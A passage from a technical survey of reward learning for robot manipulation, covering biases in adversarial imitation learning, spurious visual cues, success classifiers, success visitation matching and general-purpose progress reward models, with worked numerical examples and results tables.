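The discriminator's step-by-step scores are sensible, since opening the drawer has the highest D and knocking the cabinet over has the lowest. But under the first formula the arm earns the most reward by hovering, and under the second by knocking the cabinet over. AIRL's formula, in the last row, correctly ranks opening the drawer highest here. It may not do so early in training, because the discriminator easily distinguishes an untrained policy from the demonstrations, so nearly every step has a negative reward. If a clumsy but successful attempt has D = 0.1 at each step, its 20 steps total −43.9, and knocking the cabinet over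 again earns more reward.

A more accurate discriminator does not solve the problem, because even an ideal one can give a detour a higher return than the expert's route. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, adapted here to the drawer, the expert moves to the handle and pulls. The policy moves to the handle, backs away, returns and then pulls. With the reward −log(1 − D), the ideal discriminator for this policy gives 0.69 for each approach, 0 for backing away and 1.10 for the pull. At γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 2.44 for the detour and 1.78 for the expert's route. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, considered a discriminator that rewards every expert action equally and gives nothing for any other action. Even then, looping just before the goal earns more than finishing when γ is above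 about 0.62.

The same bias can make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed D at 0.5 for every input, which made the reward a constant 0.69 with no information from the demonstrations. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls, the policy still reached about a third of the expert's score and outperformed behaviour cloning. Orsini and colleagues found that on tasks where longer episodes go with better behaviour, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other reward formulas, but only when they left the bias uncorrected.

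Freire, Gleave and colleagues isolated the effect in *DERAIL* (2020) with a three-state task in which the agent can either keep going or end the episode. Every step has a reward of +1 in one version and −1 in the other. Two implementations of generative adversarial imitation learning matched the expert in the first version and did worse than random in the second. A third implementation succeeded in the second version and failed in the first.

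### Giving the end of an episode its own reward

Kostrikov and colleagues' repair adds an absorbing state, a state that the robot enters when the episode ends and never leaves. An extra input marks it, and all its other inputs are zero. The discriminator sees this state in both the demonstrations and the rollouts, and learns a reward for it as for any other state. The return from the last real step is then

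r(s_T, a_T) + γr_a + γ²r_a + …,

where r_a is the learned reward of the absorbing state. In the drawer example, let γ be 0.99 and let D be 0.5 in the absorbing state, so that r_a = 0.69. Opening the drawer now returns 69.3, and hovering forever returns 35.7. If the policy rarely finishes, D in the absorbing state is above 0.5 and finishing becomes still more attractive.

With this change, the simulated Kuka arm quickly learned both block tasks from the human demonstrations. The infinite sum has a closed form, γr_a / (1 − γ), but Kostrikov and colleagues found that using it was much less stable than letting the value network learn the sum. Methods without a separate discriminator need a similar correction. IQ-Learn assumes that absorbing states have a value of zero, and *LS-IQ* (2023) replaces that assumption with a closed-form value.

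The repair can reward failure almost as much as success when both end the episode. In the same example, knocking the cabinet over after three steps leads to the same absorbing state and returns 67.4, only 3 per cent less than opening the drawer. Jena and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds. In one, opening any of four doors ended the episode, but only the red door counted as success. In the worlds with more than one kind of ending, both the absorbing-state method and log D settled on poor policies. They recommend log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative and did better in these worlds. Their theoretical argument assumes a discriminator that always gives expert actions a positive reward and other actions an equally large negative one. This assumption rules out the early-training problem that Kostrikov and colleagues identified. They also had 1,000 expert rollouts, far more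 than a robotics laboratory would usually collect.

Another option is to make every episode the same length. Chirra and colleagues did this for their simulated robots but not for their arcade games, where it significantly degraded performance. A fixed length can also conflict with human demonstrations. In Orsini and colleagues' door and hammer tasks, people stopped when they judged the task complete, but the policy had to act for exactly 200 steps, so it may have been unable to match the demonstrations exactly.

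The problem also arises when a person stops the robot. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes fine-tuning a policy while an expert can press an emergency stop. Even with the reward for interventions set to zero, treating each stop as the end of the task taught the policy to avoid stops above all else, and its success rate fell sharply. The remedy is to treat the stop as a truncation, so the recording ends but the value estimate still includes the rewards expected afterward.

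### Cues that have nothing to do with the task

A discriminator that receives camera images can distinguish the expert from the robot by details unrelated to behaviour. The lighting may differ because the demonstrations were recorded in the morning and the rollouts in the evening, or the gripper may have been scratched in between. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, explain why this gets worse as the policy improves. At first, the robot's clumsy movements distinguish it from the expert. Once it moves well, mostly irrelevant differences remain, and the discriminator relies on them more. An image generator can remove such differences because it controls every pixel, but a robot cannot change the lighting or the initial positions of the objects.

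A gradient penalty can even favour an irrelevant cue, because it limits the discriminator's slope. Suppose each image has 64 × 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers between 0 and 1. If the demonstrations are brighter by 0.05 throughout, the two sets of images are 0.05 × √12,288, or about 5.5, apart in Euclidean distance. If closing the gripper on the handle changes 300 of the numbers by 0.2, it moves the image by only about 3.5. With a slope of at most 1, the discriminator can therefore separate its outputs further by using the brightness than by using the grasp. Żołna and colleagues warn that strong regularisation can make the problem worse when the irrelevant cue is easier to use. They also tried spectral normalisation, which did slightly better than no regulariser but still failed when irrelevant objects were on the table.

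Their own method, TRAIL, trains the discriminator to ignore differences present before the task has begun. It takes the first ten frames of each demonstration and rollout, when the arm has hardly done anything. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of these frames correctly, the algorithm reverses the training objective on them, which pushes the discriminator away from whatever cue it was using. The designer doesn't have to list the irrelevant cues. Unlike Ovinnikov and colleagues' invariance penalty, TRAIL can detect a cue that all the demonstrations share, because it compares the demonstrations with the rollouts.

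Żołna and colleagues tested TRAIL on simulated Jaco and Sawyer arms, with 100 human demonstrations per task. The table shows results for lifting a red block, alone or with two irrelevant blocks nearby. The score is about the number of steps, out of 200, in which the robot was holding the block up. Augmentation means randomly cropping and rotating the images, changing their colours and adding noise.

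| Task | Ordinary discriminator, augmentation | Ordinary discriminator, no augmentation | TRAIL, augmentation | TRAIL, no augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red block alone | 165 | 115 | 155 | 165 |
| Two irrelevant blocks added | 30 | 5 | 180 | 10 |

With the extra blocks, the ordinary discriminator had memorised the blocks' initial positions in all 100 demonstrations. It confidently recognised those demonstrations but classified 25 new ones as the robot's work. The ordinary method did much better when Żołna and colleagues started the robot's training episodes from the recorded positions, so that the positions no longer distinguished the robot's episodes from the demonstrations. This is strong evidence that the block positions caused the failure. TRAIL also failed without augmentation, as the last column shows, so it is not sufficient by itself.

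TRAIL matched the human demonstrators on four further evaluations: lifting, stacking blocks, stacking a banana and inserting a block. Behaviour cloning made partial progress on lifting and solved none of the others. TRAIL also succeeded when the gripper in the demonstrations was a different colour, a change that reduced the ordinary method's score.

TRAIL uses the first ten frames to identify what to remove, so it can miss irrelevant details that appear later, such as a scratch that faces the camera only during the grasp. Using more than about 20 frames gradually reduced performance, presumably because later frames contain some of the task. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* describes Masked IRL, which instead uses a language model to identify the parts of the state that matter for the task.

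If the reward depends on an irrelevant cue that the robot can influence, the policy may learn to seek out that cue. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) compares this to a camera operator who is told to produce pictures that look like photographs of cows and ends up photographing the grass. A robot with a wrist-mounted camera could similarly learn to point the camera at a familiar background.

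### Successes that count as failures

Adversarial training labels every rollout "not expert", even those in which the robot opens the drawer perfectly. With unlimited data this would do little harm, because successes would still get a higher reward than failures. If 60 per cent of the policy's behaviour is as good as the expert's, the ideal D is 1 / (1 + 0.6), or 0.625, for that behaviour and 0 for failures. With only a few dozen demonstrations, however, the discriminator can reduce its loss further by using irrelevant differences to distinguish the expert's successes from the robot's.

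Żołna and colleagues dealt with this by keeping successes out of the rollout data. In the experiments in the table, both methods ended a training episode once the discriminator's score had stayed above the episode's median for ten steps. This early stopping was enough for an ordinary discriminator to reach human performance on three simpler tasks with the Jaco arm, but not on block insertion.

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, change the loss instead. They treat the demonstrations as successes and the rollouts as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. Let η be the share of successes in the mixture. The loss for calling all rollouts failures is then η times the loss for calling successes failures, plus 1 − η times the loss for calling failures failures. Only the last part is wanted, and the demonstrations give an estimate of the part to subtract. The corrected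 loss is

η × (loss for calling demonstrations successes) + [(loss for calling rollouts failures) − η × (loss for calling demonstrations failures)].

If 60 of 100 rollouts succeed and those 60 look like the demonstrations, the subtraction cancels the part of the loss that would lower their scores. The ideal D is then 1 for successes and 0 for failures, however good the policy becomes. The expression in square brackets estimates a loss that cannot be negative, but a large network can drive the estimate below zero by memorising the demonstrations. Xu and Denil therefore reverse the update when the estimate falls below a set threshold.

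They compared the corrected method with ordinary adversarial imitation on a simulated Jaco arm, using reward models that took only camera images as input. Both methods used image augmentation. The demonstrations came from trained policies, 50 for lifting a toy banana and 200 for stacking one cube on another. On lifting, the corrected method learned faster and came close to the expert's performance. Its discriminator continued to accept all held-out demonstrations, while the ordinary one rejected more of them as training went on. On stacking, the ordinary discriminator began to overfit after 10 million steps. The corrected method did far better, though it did not reach the best possible performance.

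The main difficulty is choosing η, the assumed share of successes among the policy's rollouts. The true share rises as the policy improves, but Xu and Denil kept η fixed. On lifting, 0.5 worked best, while the discriminator classified every rollout as a failure at low values and as a success at high ones. Orsini and colleagues found that 0.7 worked well on most of their tasks. In their experiments, the correction did best on the two tasks with human demonstrations but was weaker elsewhere, partly because it needed a very low discriminator learning rate. The loss also doesn't determine which rollouts count as successes. Xu and Denil note that this depends on the network's tendencies, so a robot that neatly opens the top drawer might be rewarded as if it had opened the middle one.

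### The same correction for a fixed reward model

Xu and Denil also studied reward models that stay fixed while the policy trains. They fitted a network to images with known rewards, taken from policies at different stages of learning. These models gave high rewards to unfamiliar behaviour, whereas the adversarial models gave low rewards to good behaviour. In the lifting task, the arm dropped the object and moved the gripper out of the camera's view, and the predicted reward stayed high. In the stacking task, the arm blocked the camera's view of all the objects.

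One remedy is a second network that predicts whether the reward model is reliable for a given image. Its positive examples are the reward model's training images, and its unlabelled examples come from the policy's experience. The predicted reward is set to zero unless this network's output is above 0.5. With this filter, the policy did about as well on lifting as one trained on the true reward, and it learned to stack. Labelling all the policy's experience as unreliable, rather than leaving it unlabelled, made the filter overfit and reject good behaviour.

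They also tried taking the lowest prediction from several reward models. This helped at first on a simulated walking task, but performance then deteriorated because none of the models was reliable on the policy's new behaviour. The filter does not rely on disagreement between models, but it requires non-negative rewards, since replacing a negative reward with zero would make unfamiliar behaviour more attractive. It may also withhold reward from a good solution that looks unlike anything in the training data.

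### A reward that disappears when training succeeds

When generative adversarial imitation learning reaches its optimum and D is 0.5 everywhere, the reward −log(1 − D) is 0.69 at every step. Kostrikov and colleagues tested this constant reward on Hopper. A new policy trained on it learns nothing about the task except to prolong episodes if their length can vary.

Real training stops short of this point, but the saved discriminator may still provide a poor reward for training a new policy. It has most recently learned to distinguish the expert from a nearly competent policy. A new policy makes more basic mistakes, such as missing the cabinet altogether, that the discriminator may no longer classify correctly. *EvIL* (2024) proposes three changes to make learned rewards reusable. It keeps training the discriminator on rollouts from all past policies, averages the rewards from several discriminators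 that each have their own policy, and occasionally resets the policy at random so that it explores again.

AIRL keeps a reward even when D is 0.5. In the earlier grasping example, the full training signal, f − log π, ends at zero for both grasps, but f is still 1.10 higher for "above" than for "side". Training a new policy therefore requires saving f, or the state-only reward g, and discarding the old policy's log π. Fu and colleagues demonstrated the practical advantage of keeping a reward when they retrained the disabled ant.

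Saving f does not correct the other errors. Kostrikov and colleagues found that AIRL also needed a learned reward for absorbing states to avoid ending episodes too early. Irrelevant cues can also stay in f permanently, because the ideal f contains the term log(ρ_E(s) / ρ_π(s)), which disappears only if the policy visits each state as often as the expert does. Suppose 90 per cent of the demonstration images but only 10 per cent of the rollout images are bright, and the robot cannot change the lighting. This term then adds ln 9, or 2.20, to f in every bright image and subtracts the same amount in every dim one. The state-only form does not help, since brightness is part of the observed state. If one side of a new workspace is sunlit, a policy trained on f gains 4.39 per step by staying on that side, but only 1.10 by choosing the expert's preferred grasp.

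## Learning a reward from task outcomes

A demonstration shows one way to succeed, and an outcome label records whether one of the robot's own attempts worked. Labels can correct mistakes that more demonstrations would repeat. For example, every demonstrator nudged the cabinet before pulling. Once the robot has opened the drawer as often without a nudge as with one, its labels show that the nudge makes no difference.

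However, an outcome label carries very little information. The outcome reward is 0 whether the arm missed the handle at the start or let go of it at the end. Learning from outcomes therefore requires a reliable way to judge success and a way to turn those judgments into a process reward, which scores every step.

### Success classifiers and how policies exploit them

In simulation, a line of code can check how far a drawer is open. On a real robot, checking success requires a person, a sensor or a classifier that estimates from a camera image whether the task is finished. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, note that HIL-SERL, a system for training real robot arms, takes its reward from a small image classifier. They instead use a pretrained vision-language model, which recognised a closed tap with 42 per cent accuracy on its own and 100 per cent accuracy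 with reference pictures.

Positive examples for a classifier are easy to collect, because a person can arrange the finished scene by hand and photograph it. Choosing the negatives is harder. Suppose the task is to open a cabinet drawer, and the negatives come from random arm motions, which rarely go near the cabinet. The positive images then show an open drawer with the gripper beside it, and the negatives show a shut drawer with the gripper somewhere else. The gripper's position alone separates the two sets, so a policy may score well by parking the gripper in front of a shut drawer. If the classifier is frozen, it will keep rewarding that behavior. Xu and Denil's fixed reward models had a similar fault.

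Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, avoid freezing the classifier. Their method, VICE, adds the policy's own states to the negatives throughout training. It learns p(s, a), the probability that the success event happens at a given step, and puts it where AIRL's discriminator has exp(f):

D(s, a) = p(s, a) / (p(s, a) + π(a | s)).

When the policy starts holding the gripper in front of the closed drawer, those states become negative examples, so the discriminator has to rely on the drawer rather than the gripper.

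VICE can also maximise the probability that the event happens at least once, whereas ordinary IRL in effect assumes that it happens at every step. Suppose an arm has two steps left. It can stay where it is, with a 0.4 chance of success at each step, or regrasp, with a 0.1 chance at the first step and 0.9 at the second. If the chances are independent, the probability of success at both steps is 0.16 for staying and 0.09 for regrasping, but the probability of at least one success is 0.64 for staying and 0.91 for regrasping. Regrasping is therefore the better choice for a task that needs to be finished only once.

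Fu, Singh and colleagues compared VICE with a classifier trained once, on success states and states from a random policy. The tasks were a maze, a four-legged ant walking to a goal, and a simulated seven-jointed arm pushing a cylinder. The table gives the final distance from the goal (lower is better) for the "at least once" version, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Success examples | Frozen classifier | VICE | True success signal |
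|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, from images | 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 500 | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Pushing, from images | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The ant started 3 metres from its goal, so with the frozen classifier it ended up further away than it began. On the pushing task, VICE did better than the true success signal, which is zero outside the goal region and so gives no guidance on how to reach it. VICE also did better on the ant task, but those results varied widely between runs. All three tasks were simulated, and few people would photograph 10,000 finished scenes to train a real robot. AIhub's *The ingredients of real world robotic reinforcement learning* (2020) describes a system for real robots that trains its classifier in a similar way, with a user's images of success as positive examples and the policy's data as negative examples.

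Like the adversarial imitation methods described earlier, VICE treats the robot's own successes as negative examples. A later version, VICE-RAQ, asks a person to label some of the robot's states, so that successes can become positive ones. In *DrS*, Mu, Liu and Su (2024) tested VICE-RAQ on three families of simulated manipulation tasks, replacing the person with unlimited access to the simulator's success check. VICE-RAQ still failed on all three. They suggest that a classifier trained only to recognise finished states gives low rewards to nearly everything an untrained policy does, so the policy has little to learn from.

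### Success visitation matching

A remedy is to apply the label to the whole episode instead of its final state. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, compare how often each step occurs in successful and failed episodes. Let w⁺(s, a) be the share of successful episodes in which the robot takes action a in state s at step h, and let w⁻(s, a) be the same share for failed episodes. The reward at step h is

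r(s, a) = outcome reward + λ × clip(log(w⁺(s, a) / w⁻(s, a))).

The clip keeps the logarithm between −β and β, and λ sets the weight of the process reward. By convention, a step that appears in no successful episode gets the minimum, −β, even if it appears in no failed episode either.

Suppose the robot has succeeded 20 times and failed 80 times. At step 40, it was pulling the middle handle in 15 of the successes and 8 of the failures, or shares of 0.75 and 0.10. The log of their ratio is ln 7.5, or about 2.01. With λ = 0.05, the value used on one of the benchmarks, the reward for that step is about 0.10. The robot never pulled the top handle at step 40 in a successful episode, so the reward for doing so is −λβ. A nudge that is equally common in successes and failures gets zero reward.

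By Bayes' rule, the log ratio equals the log-odds that an episode containing this step succeeded, minus the log-odds of success overall. In the example, the odds of success are 15 to 8 (1.875) after the pull and 20 to 80 (0.25) overall, and 1.875 / 0.25 is again 7.5. The reward therefore measures how much better than average the robot's chances of success were after that step.

Robots almost never revisit exactly the same state, so Tsao and colleagues estimate the ratio with a discriminator D trained to separate steps in successful episodes from steps in failed ones. As in adversarial imitation, log D − log(1 − D) gives the log ratio if the discriminator trains on equal numbers of steps from each set. If it trains on the sets in proportion to their size, the same expression gives the log-odds of success. Equal sampling did slightly better on average and was essential on three of seven tasks.

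The full procedure is:

1. Run the pretrained policy, typically for 20 episodes, and sort the episodes into successes and failures.
2. Train the discriminator on the two sets.
3. Run the current policy for another episode and add it to the appropriate set.
4. Update the discriminator, then update the policy on the combined reward, and return to step 3.

Tsao and colleagues describe this method as adversarial IRL with successful episodes in place of demonstrations. It uses AIRL's reward formula, but its discriminator is an ordinary classifier without AIRL's explicit reward term. Unlike AIRL, it adds each successful episode to the positive examples and uses only failures as negatives, so the two sets stay different as the policy improves.

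If there is no clipping, the expected process reward over an episode is

λ × sum over steps of [KL(policy ‖ failures) − KL(policy ‖ successes)],

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between visitation distributions. Maximising it pulls the policy towards past successes and pushes it away from past failures.

### When the optimal policy is safe

Tsao and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises the combined reward also maximises the probability of success, provided the dynamics are deterministic and the shares come from actual counts. This holds for any positive λ and β, whichever policies collected the episodes. Without those conditions, adding a process reward could change which behaviour is best.

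If an episode fails although success was possible at the start, then at some step the robot took an action after which it could no longer finish in time. With deterministic dynamics, no successful episode can contain that action at that step, or anything that follows it, so the robot gets the minimum reward of −λβ at every step from then on. A success with the same beginning would have earned at least −λβ at each of those steps, plus 1 for completion, so every such failure is worth at least 1 less.

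This guarantee is narrower than the one for potential-based shaping, which holds under all dynamics. The visitation term comes from episodes in one environment and preserves the optimal policy only in that environment. It can also favour some successful policies over others, typically those that resemble past successes.

With random dynamics, a lucky success can mislead the robot. Suppose it yanked the drawer once and the gripper didn't slip, although yanking works only 10 per cent of the time. The yank appears in one success and no failures, so its log ratio is infinite and the clip reduces it to β. With β = 20 and λ = 0.05, the yank earns a process reward of 1, as much as completing the task, so its expected total is 1 + 0.1, or 1.1. A careful pull that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, in data with equal numbers of successes and failures, has a log ratio of ln 9 and an expected total of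 0.11 + 0.9, or 1.01. A robot that considers only this step will therefore yank. The next few failures correct the estimate, but that correction comes from new data, not the theorem.

The requirement for counts also matters because the proof depends on every hopeless step receiving exactly the minimum reward. Tsao and colleagues regard the requirement as a convenience and say that the result extends to continuous spaces with suitable function approximators. But a trained network may score a gripper that has just missed the handle almost as high as one that has caught it. It also has no rule that gives unfamiliar steps the minimum reward, so it can overrate behaviour that appears in neither set.

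The experiments also depart from the theory by using a single discriminator for all time steps. A robot hovering beside the handle at step 10 of 100 can still succeed, but at step 95 it may be too late. Without the step number, the discriminator cannot distinguish the two cases and may keep rewarding the hovering. When hovering episodes fail, they become negative examples and lower that reward, so continual updating partly makes up for the missing step number. This may be why adding the step number to the discriminator's input did not improve average performance.

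### Results with pretrained policies

Most of the experiments improve a policy that already succeeds some of the time. Tsao and colleagues used two reinforcement learning methods. DSRL chooses the noise from which a diffusion policy generates its actions, and residual reinforcement learning adds a small learned correction to each action. The table summarises the results. LIBERO, RoboCasa and Robomimic are simulated benchmarks, WidowX is a real six-jointed arm, and π₀ is a pretrained vision-language-action model with 3.3 billion parameters.

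| Setting | Tasks | With success visitation matching | With the outcome reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, kitchen scenes | 16 | Above 80% success in each scene | Slower, with lower final success |
| RoboCasa, counter to cabinet | 3 | About 90% success | No improvement |
| WidowX | 3 | Above 80% success | No improvement on two tasks |
| π₀ on LIBERO | 4 | 90% success in about half the steps | 90% success |
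| Robomimic, from 200 demonstrations | 2 | Same as generative adversarial imitation | Much worse |

The WidowX tasks were putting a toy corn cob in a pot, opening a drawer and covering a knife with a cloth. A person marked each success, and training took about 60 to 90 minutes. Each success rate comes from 20 attempts, so a measured 80 per cent has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The real arm's dynamics are not strictly deterministic, so these results are evidence that the method works outside the conditions of its theorem.

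The starting policies on LIBERO succeeded between 1 and 55 per cent of the time. At 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success in the 20 initial episodes is only 18 per cent, and the discriminator has no positive examples until one occurs. Success visitation matching makes good use of successes, but it depends on the policy to produce the first one. The shortage of successes also handicapped one comparison method, a version of adversarial imitation whose only positive examples were the successes among those first 20 episodes.

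Outcome labels added little on Robomimic, where the robot started from scratch with 200 human demonstrations and initially failed every attempt. Generative adversarial imitation, which treats all of the robot's attempts as negative examples, therefore had nearly the same training data as success visitation matching, and it did equally well without using outcomes. Tsao and colleagues add that the tasks were simple enough for a few successful examples to show what success looks like. Labels should matter more once the robot often succeeds, because its successes should then no longer be used as negative examples.

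Another experiment on a Robomimic task mixed successful episodes into the negatives. The policy improved faster when the negatives contained more failures, so examples of what to avoid helped in addition to examples of what to copy. On seven LIBERO tasks, reinforcement learning on the process reward did better than maximising the discriminator D directly, choosing the candidate action with the highest D, or cloning the actions from successful episodes.

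### Reusing the reward on new objects

These experiments keep updating the reward for the current task. Mu and colleagues instead tested whether a finished reward can train new policies. Their method, DrS, also trains discriminators on success and failure, but it divides the task into stages. To open a cabinet door, the robot approaches the handle, grasps it and pulls, and then lets the door come to rest. Simple checks in the simulator determine the current stage.

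The discriminator for stage k takes episodes that got beyond stage k as positives and all others as negatives. If u is its output for the new state, the reward is

r = k + (1/3) × tanh(u).

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, approaching the handle (stage 0) earns at most 1/3, while holding it (stage 1) earns at least 2/3. So moving to a later stage always raises the reward, and the discriminator guides the robot within each stage.

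Mu and colleagues trained rewards on one set of simulated objects and used them to train new policies on others. The picking and placing tasks used 74 objects for learning the reward and about 1,600 for training the new policies, the tap tasks used 10 and 50, and the cabinet door tasks used 4 and 6. On all three types of task, the learned rewards did better than a reward that only counted completed stages, and on the first two they did about as well as the benchmark's handwritten rewards. Policies trained with rewards learned only from recorded data never succeeded.

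Transfer in the pick-and-place task required both stages and a success–failure discriminator. Without stages, the discriminator trained its first policy about as well as the full method did, but it failed to train new ones. The same happened with generative adversarial imitation, even when Mu and colleagues added a reward for completed stages. Success on the original task is therefore poor evidence that a reward can be reused.

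DrS requires more supervision than a single success label, but far less than a handwritten reward. For the cabinet door, the benchmark's designers spent over a month on a reward with more than 20 adjustable parameters. DrS needed two yes-or-no checks: whether the gripper holds the handle and whether the door is open far enough. The new objects belonged to the same families as the old ones, so the results don't show that a reward for doors would work on drawers.

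### Predicting the probability of success

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, predict success directly instead of using stages. At each step, their reward model, eVTA₀, estimates the probability that the current policy will eventually succeed, given what has happened so far. eVTA₀ is a vision-language model that takes the task description and five recent observations as input. It learns from successful and failed rollouts.

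One way to train a model to predict the probability of success is to use the final outcome as the target for every step. Wu and colleagues use bootstrapping instead. The outcome is the target only for the last step, and the target for every other step is the prediction for the step after it, made by a slowly updated copy of the model. This works because the probability of success at one step equals the average of its possible values at the next, weighted by how likely each is. For example, if the probability is 0.6 and the next observation will change it to either 0.9 or 0.3, the two must be equally likely.

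Both approaches estimate the same probability, but the bootstrapped targets are less noisy. In this example, the final outcome has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, while the next probability has a variance of 0.09. This comparison assumes that the next prediction is correct, which it isn't early in training. On LIBERO, the bootstrapped model's rewards followed the order of events in expert demonstrations more closely, with an average correlation of 0.84 against 0.37 for the model trained on final outcomes. Training on final outcomes gave slightly more accurate predictions at the end of an episode, with a mean squared error of 0.04 against 0.06.

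Wu and colleagues also changed the training labels for failures, because some failed episodes run out of time just short of success. They gave such episodes a target above zero if they resembled successful ones. This provides more guidance, but the output is no longer strictly a probability of success.

The policy's reward is p − 1 rather than p. This avoids the bias towards long episodes but, like log D, can reward ending an episode early. For example, opening the drawer in 20 steps with an average p of 0.8 totals −4, which is lower than the −2.7 from knocking over the cabinet in 3 steps with p at 0.1. Using p − 1 avoids this problem only if a failed episode continues to its full length or receives an equivalent penalty.

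Success visitation matching, DrS and eVTA₀ all estimate the probability of success, but they turn the estimate into different rewards. The table shows the reward each formula gives for the same probability, assuming that successes and failures are equally common and leaving out the weights and stage numbers.

| Probability of success | Log-odds (success visitation matching) | tanh of the log-odds (DrS) | p − 1 (eVTA₀) |
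|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.60 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| 0.10 | −2.20 | −0.98 | −0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.98 | −0.10 |

Improving the chance of success, p, from 1 to 10 per cent raises the log-odds by 2.40 but p − 1 by only 0.09. Log-odds therefore give a weak policy a stronger signal, though they also magnify errors in small probabilities. Tsao and colleagues compared formulas and found that the log-odds generally worked best, but every formula did better than the outcome reward alone.

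On four LIBERO task suites, eVTA₀ raised a pretrained policy's success rate by 5.4 to 13.8 percentage points after 6,400 practice episodes. On the suite of long tasks, it raised the rate by 10.8 points, while training on the outcome alone lowered it by 1.4. Wu and colleagues list only one random seed, so the smaller gains are uncertain.

An ordinary reinforcement learning critic, the network that estimates expected return, should learn the same probability of success if the only reward is 1 for success and there is no discounting. In a direct comparison, eVTA₀ predicted success better than the critic, and its rewards led to steady improvement while the outcome reward did not. But eVTA₀ also had the advantage of a large pretrained model and earlier training on 1,600 rollouts.

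The success probability depends on the policy, so an estimate of it becomes outdated as the policy improves. A state that was hopeless for the old policy may be easy for the new one. Wu and colleagues therefore used a real Franka arm to test a version that collected 50 rollouts, updated the reward and the policy, and repeated the process. The fixed version trained its reward once on the same total of 100 rollouts. The table gives successes out of 50 attempts.

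| Task | Starting policy | After round 1 | After round 2 | Fixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot from a moving conveyor to a plate | 32 | 35 | 42 | 36 |
| One shuttlecock onto another | 30 | 38 | 43 | 39 |

Most of the gain came from unfamiliar positions, orientations and colours, where successes rose from 8 to 17 out of 25 with the carrot and from 9 to 16 out of 20 with the shuttlecock. The learned reward produced only four to six more successes in 50 attempts than the fixed reward, a difference that could be due to chance. The reward model needed no demonstrations, but the starting policies had learned from 20 and 60 demonstrations.

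### What demonstrations and outcomes can each determine

Cao and colleagues proved that demonstrations from one environment determine the reward only up to an arbitrary number for each state. Outcome labels remove part of that ambiguity by identifying which final states count as success. A robot that keeps pushing at a barrier gets a failure label, however closely its actions match the demonstrator's. But the labels cover only what the robot has tried, so a policy that never succeeds produces no positive examples.

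Outcome labels also don't specify how the robot should do the task. Mu and colleagues removed single-door cabinets from their tests because a robot could open them by kicking the side of the door, and easily learned to do so from the success signal alone. A kick and a careful pull get the same label if it records only whether the door is open. Demonstrations rule out the kick, or at least make it look unlike expert behaviour.

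Using both demonstrations and task outcomes helps with the first success and with later correction, but it does not ensure that the robot does the task the way the demonstrator did. Success visitation matching puts demonstrations and the robot's own successes in the same set of positives, so a successful kick counts as a good example. To prevent that, the designer has to add a separate reward for style or use a stricter definition of success. The definition also has to specify the right object. If the judge accepts any open drawer, a policy that opens the top one is optimal under the outcome reward even when the task calls for a different drawer, and the theorem does not rule this out.

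## General-purpose reward models and the failures they score too highly

A general-purpose reward model takes a video of a robot and a written instruction and returns a score, even for tasks absent from its training data. The rewards in the earlier sections each cover one task or one family of objects, and success visitation matching gets its negative examples from the robot's own failures at the task. A general model has to recognise failure in tasks nobody has tried yet, but it learns from large robot datasets that consist mostly of successful demonstrations. As a result, it often gives high scores to videos in which the robot spills something, loses its grip or chooses the wrong drawer.

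Reward misgeneralisation means that a learned reward gives wrong scores to behaviour unlike its training data, whether or not any policy produces that behaviour. A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Suppose a sensor on the middle drawer supplies a perfect reward, and that drawer has a red handle throughout training. The policy may learn to pull red handles. If somebody then moves the red handle to the top drawer, the robot opens the top drawer and the sensor correctly gives it zero, so further practice would correct the policy. If a reward model mistakes the top drawer for the middle one, practice makes the mistake more frequent. A person can tell the two faults apart by scoring the behaviour by hand and comparing the result with the reward.

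### Elapsed time as a label for progress

Nobody has labelled every frame of a million robot videos with the amount of progress made, so most reward models use the clock. If a successful demonstration has T frames, frame t gets the label t/T. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, trained a network R on such labels by minimising

Σ (R(first t frames, instruction) − t/T)² + Σ R(first t frames of an unrelated video, instruction)².

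The first sum trains the model to output a score that rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a demonstration, and the second trains it to keep the score at 0 when the video shows a different task. The training data were about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks, plus about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot data.

In a successful demonstration, everything advances together. The arm moves along its path, the drawer slides out and time passes, so the labels cannot show which of these matters. Consider only the pull on the drawer. Let m be the share of the arm's motion completed and d the share of the drawer's travel, and suppose that m = d = t/T in every demonstration. Then the score

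wm + (1 − w)d

fits the labels perfectly for any weight w. Now suppose the gripper slips off halfway and the arm finishes the motion without the drawer, so that m = 1 and d = 0.5. The score is 0.5 + 0.5w. A model that relies only on the drawer gives 0.5, and one that relies only on the arm gives full marks. More successful demonstrations would not separate the two, because they would all have m = d.

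A network can also predict progress from a frame's position in the video instead of from what the frame shows. Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that this could happen when they marked every frame with its position. They therefore marked only the first frame, which still lets the network tell a push from a pull.

Pretrained vision-language models have a similar weakness, even without training on time labels. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024) introduces Generative Value Learning (GVL), which prompts such a model to estimate the progress in each frame of a video. Prompting with the frames in order did not produce meaningful estimates, possibly because the model used the order as a cue. GVL shuffles all the frames except the first, which it keeps in place as a reference. Shuffling removes the order cue, but the model can still mistake an arm position that looks late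 in the task for actual progress.

### Invented failures, preferences and grades

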